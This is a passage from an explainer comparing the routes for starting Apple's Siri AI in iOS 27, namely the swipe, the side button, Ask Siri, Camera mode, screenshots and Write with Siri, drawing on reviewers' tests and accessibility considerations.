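| Compatible iPhone in the EU | No | No | No |
| Compatible iPhone in China | No | No | No |
| Mac in the EU with Siri AI on | No island; Siri is in Spotlight | Yes | Yes |

People on the waitlist probably keep the old controls until they get access, since the new ones depend on Siri AI.

### Turning off just one control

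As of iOS 27.2, the swipe that opens Search or Ask has no separate switch, so someone who keeps opening Search or Ask by accident can't turn off the swipe without also losing Write with Siri.

It's unclear whether users can turn off Ask Siri or Write with Siri separately. Apple's instructions for turning Siri on and off don't include a way to remove Ask Siri from menus while keeping the rest of Siri AI, and they don't cover Write with Siri. A switch could exist elsewhere in Settings.

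The spoken phrases have their own setting. A user who is tired of Siri responding to conversations on television can stop it from listening for its name and still use all three new controls.

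## How the routes to Siri compare in use

An iPhone user with Siri AI can start a request in at least eight ways. Apple lists seven of them together in its user guide for iOS 27. The eighth is Write with Siri, which Apple covers separately.

| Route | What the user does | What comes with the request | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Says "Siri" or "Hey Siri", then asks | The spoken words, and the screen if relevant | Quiet places, or rooms with several Apple devices |
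| Side button | Holds it and asks | The same | When the phone is in a bag |
| Headphones | Holds the button on EarPods, or uses AirPods | Mainly the spoken words | Answers the user has to look at |
| Swipe | Swipes down from the top centre, then types or speaks | The question, and the screen if relevant | Checking notifications out of habit |
| Ask Siri | Touches and holds an item, taps Ask Siri, types | The chosen item and the question | Apps whose menus lack it |
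| Siri mode in Camera | Opens Camera, taps Siri, takes a picture | The picture, and a question if there is one | Things already on the phone |
| Screenshot | Presses side and volume up buttons, taps an icon | A picture of the screen | Long pages |
| Write with Siri | Taps the button above the keyboard and describes the text | The description and any text already there | Questions that aren't about writing |

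Apple tells users that they need an internet connection for Siri, whichever route they take.

People can also type in the Siri app or talk to their Apple Watch. According to Apple, the watch's Smart Stack, a scrolling set of widgets, sometimes shows a suggestion to continue a recent conversation.

### The camera and the screenshot

Two of the routes start with a picture. Both grew out of Visual Intelligence, an Apple Intelligence feature for identifying and asking about things in the camera's view. It arrived in iOS 18.2, opened with the Camera Control, a button on the side of some newer iPhones. iOS 26 extended it to screenshots, as MacRumors explains.

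In iOS 27, people with Siri AI can use it in the Camera app, where it is a mode next to Photo. *How to Use Siri Mode in Camera App on iPhone* (Kagui, 2026) describes trying this mode on an iPhone 17 Pro Max in August. Pointing the camera at something sometimes brought up a label straight away, but only for animals and the occasional plant. Tapping the Siri button, which replaces the shutter button, worked better and brought up some information about the picture. From there, Kagui could tap a magnifying glass to find similar images, or an icon in the bottom left corner to ask a question.

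On iPhones with a Camera Control, holding it down opens the Camera app directly in Siri mode. A short press opens the app in its ordinary mode, which iDrop News' *Visual Intelligence Finds Its True Home in the iOS 27 Camera App* describes as a subtle but useful improvement. The iPhone 15 Pro doesn't have a Camera Control, but its owners can reach Siri mode through the Camera app. Apple also lets people open Visual Intelligence from the Action button, the Lock Screen or Control Center.

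Siri mode is most useful when you would otherwise have to copy something by hand. PhoneArena describes pointing the camera at a flyer to add several events to the calendar at once, and at a membership card's barcode to add the card to Apple's Wallet app. MacRumors also describes using it to split a restaurant bill, which works only in the US, and to check whether a meal is nutritious, though Siri doesn't count the calories.

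Each picture the user asks about starts a new conversation in the Siri app, even if they only wanted to identify a plant. iDrop News expects this to make the app "a bit cluttered".

To take a screenshot, the user presses the side and volume up buttons together. They can then tap one icon to ask a question or another to search, and an action may appear between the two. Screenshots work well for things that won't stay on the screen, such as a frame of a video. They work poorly for long articles because they capture only the visible part. They may also capture things the user didn't mean to include, such as the name at the top of a private chat.

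### One menu, three routes

Suppose someone has a photo of a restaurant menu and wants to know which dishes are vegetarian. The Photos app is open, and the menu is one thumbnail among many. If every tap, press and question counts as a step, Apple's instructions imply these sequences:

| Step | Side button | Ask Siri | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tap the photo to open it | Touch and hold the photo | Tap the photo to open it |
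| 2 | Hold the side button | Tap Ask Siri | Press the side and volume up buttons |
| 3 | Ask aloud | Type the question | Tap the question icon |
| 4 | | Send it | Type the question |
| 5 | | | Send it |

The side button takes the fewest steps, but the user has to ask aloud, perhaps at a table with other people, and Siri has to infer that "these dishes" means the ones in the photo. With Ask Siri, the user specifies the photo before asking. The screenshot route is the longest and has no obvious advantage here, although it would still work in an app whose menus don't offer Ask Siri.

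If the menu is on the table instead, the camera makes more sense. Going by Kagui's description, someone with a Camera Control would hold it down, tap the Siri button, tap the question icon, type and send, which is also five steps. Someone without one would have to open the camera app and switch modes instead of holding the control, which makes six. Either person might need fewer steps, because Siri offers some information as soon as it has the picture.

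These differences are small. Typing the question usually takes longer than an extra tap, and someone who tries two routes because they can't remember which one works loses any time they might have saved.

### David Pogue's 125 requests

The technology writer David Pogue used the beta all summer, then tested the released version with 125 requests to see how often it handled them correctly. The requests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" Pogue published every prompt and its result.

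*David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Six Colors, 2026) quotes Pogue calling the new Siri "a life changer" that could replace most Google searches and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Jason Snell, who wrote the post, agreed that it "really works" and said the results included some surprising successes and a few failures. The failures suggested that Siri needs to connect to more apps, including Apple's Health app. Snell didn't give an overall score.

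A score would be hard to interpret anyway. A list of people waiting for a reply can look complete and still leave somebody out, so it is harder to mark than a driver's licence number, which is either right or wrong. Pogue also knew Siri AI well by September and probably phrased requests in ways that had worked before. A new user asking the same things on a different phone, with less in their email, might get worse results.

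Pogue's follow-up, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), is a diary of about 24 hours and is more useful for comparing routes. Pogue had largely stopped opening apps, and describes instead holding the side button, asking a question and putting the phone away. While wrapping up a power cord before a trip, Pogue asked the watch for the time of a flight. At a hotel desk, Siri found a loyalty number while other guests waited in line.

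Pogue, a very satisfied user, mostly relied on a button that had started Siri for years. The button even let Pogue do some of what the Ask Siri menu item is for. With a new photo on the screen, "Send this to Nicki" was enough to send it. But Pogue deliberately picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential, and someone at a desk all day might type much more.

### When people can't start Siri, or don't think of it

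Several reviewers' main problem was remembering to use Siri at all. Snell had learned so thoroughly not to use it that it rarely came to mind outside of testing. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls this the "biggest hurdle" and blames Siri's 15 years of failing to live up to Apple's marketing. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, had used Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages in the car.

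*4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) describes trouble getting the right device to answer. When Persaud spoke quietly into an Apple Watch, the iPhone often responded, sometimes from another room, as had happened with the old Siri. The only way to prevent this was to hold down the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch. At other times the watch ignored "Hey Siri" with no iPhone in sight, and Persaud ended up screaming at it in the street. Persaud found Google's Gemini much better at picking the right device.

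A button doesn't have this problem, because pressing it also chooses the device.

Other people opened Siri by accident, including the users who were trying to reach their notifications. In iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, the reviewer wanted to open an app by typing its name and was surprised to see the new Siri interface in the Dynamic Island. The reviewer then tried it properly at home and was very impressed.

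Ask Siri was missing from the grid in Jordan's SwiftUI app, and at least one forum user complained that the writing option kept moving or disappearing.

### When Siri starts but doesn't deliver

Persaud also found that Siri's bubble would appear and Siri would listen to the question but then go silent, often enough "to be a trend". A user can't tell whether Siri missed the words or failed to answer them, but in either case opening Siri with a different button wouldn't obviously have helped.

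Siri's two clearest failures in Pogue's account were ordinary wrong answers. It couldn't find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, who wasn't a named person in the photo library, but it found photos taken at Apple Park. When Pogue asked for the nearest food of any kind, Siri sent Pogue to a vending machine inside a locked federal building.

Simple commands can also disappoint. Heer waited several seconds for Siri to pause some audio, and thought the old version had been at least a little faster. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, podfeet (2026), who relies on Siri during long walks, found it "very hit or miss" after the update. But the same writer was delighted when Siri confirmed a past donation to an app's maker in a second or two, citing a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder.

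Other testers had better luck with easy requests, so Apple's improvements on hard ones did not necessarily come at their expense. Techlicious compared the old and new versions over a couple of weeks. Siri turned on a 7:30 alarm, listed two others set for around the same time, and understood when the reviewer asked it to turn "those" on too. MacStories could set several timers with a single command.

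Reviewers also disagree about follow-up questions. They worked in Techlicious's test with alarms, but *I spent a week with Siri AI* from Tom's Guide reports that Siri often struggled with them. Tom's Guide liked the camera, which helped identify a weed and the right fuel for a test car, but found conversations with Gemini Live and Meta AI more fluid. Both reviewers used beta software, so Apple may have fixed some of these problems by September.

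MacStories' reviewer spent the first couple of weeks trying to replace Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Siri AI and decided that this was "the wrong approach". The reviewer found Siri AI much better at the things people already used Siri for, but it wasn't an agent like Codex.

### The case for visible buttons

If experienced technology writers forget Siri exists, people who don't follow Apple news are probably even less likely to think of it. A button can remind them when they could use it. For example, Write with Siri appears in an empty email, and Siri appears among the camera modes.

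Gadget Hacks argues that anyone swiping through the camera modes can come across a named one, whereas a hidden gesture helps only people who already know about it. iDrop News also thinks the new mode makes Visual Intelligence much more accessible. Both are judgments by technology writers, and counts of how many owners use the mode would be better evidence.

Buttons and typing also help people who can't speak to Siri, or would prefer not to. iOS 26 had accessibility settings for voice requests. Users could make Siri wait longer for them to finish speaking, and those with Siri set to US English could have it listen for atypical speech, such as speech affected by a stroke. Another setting required the word "Siri" before anything could interrupt it, so that speech from VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, didn't cut Siri off.

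All of these require finding the setting first. Apple says people can always type to Siri AI without turning on Type to Siri. That should help someone with a speech impairment, but some of the new routes can be hard for someone with a tremor, because taking a screenshot requires pressing two buttons at once and Ask Siri requires keeping a finger on an item.

Only some of the new controls are easy to see. Nothing on an ordinary screen indicates that people can swipe down from the Dynamic Island. Ask Siri has a clear label, but it appears only after users touch and hold something. The argument for visible buttons therefore supports Write with Siri and the camera mode much more than the swipe or Ask Siri.

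### The case against so many ways in

The best evidence that the new routes cause confusion is that some people kept opening Siri when they swiped for their notifications. The iDrop News reviewer was pleased by the surprise, but was testing new software and had time to explore. Someone checking whether their train is late would probably be less pleased.

The routes also look more alike than they are. A user can ask about the same photo with the side button, Ask Siri or a screenshot, but each gives Siri slightly different input. If one attempt fails, the user can't easily tell whether to rephrase the question or try another route.

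The complaint about too many entry points is mostly about the swipe, because it took over an existing gesture. People who ignore the Siri mode in Camera can go on taking photos, and Write with Siri shrinks to a small button once they start typing. A crowded menu is more annoying than either of these, but adding an item to it doesn't change what the others do.

The number of routes may also matter less than either side thinks. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post from the beta period, describes starting to turn to Siri first for trivia because its answers were good enough and calling it was "way more convenient" than opening the ChatGPT app. Siri had always been easier to open than a separate chatbot app, but the blogger hadn't bothered before because the answers weren't good enough.

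Pogue's use of the side button supports the same explanation. But both users are enthusiasts who went looking for things to ask, so their experience doesn't show how someone who gave up on Siri years ago will discover that it has improved. A label on the keyboard may do more for that person than better answers, which they won't see unless they ask Siri something.
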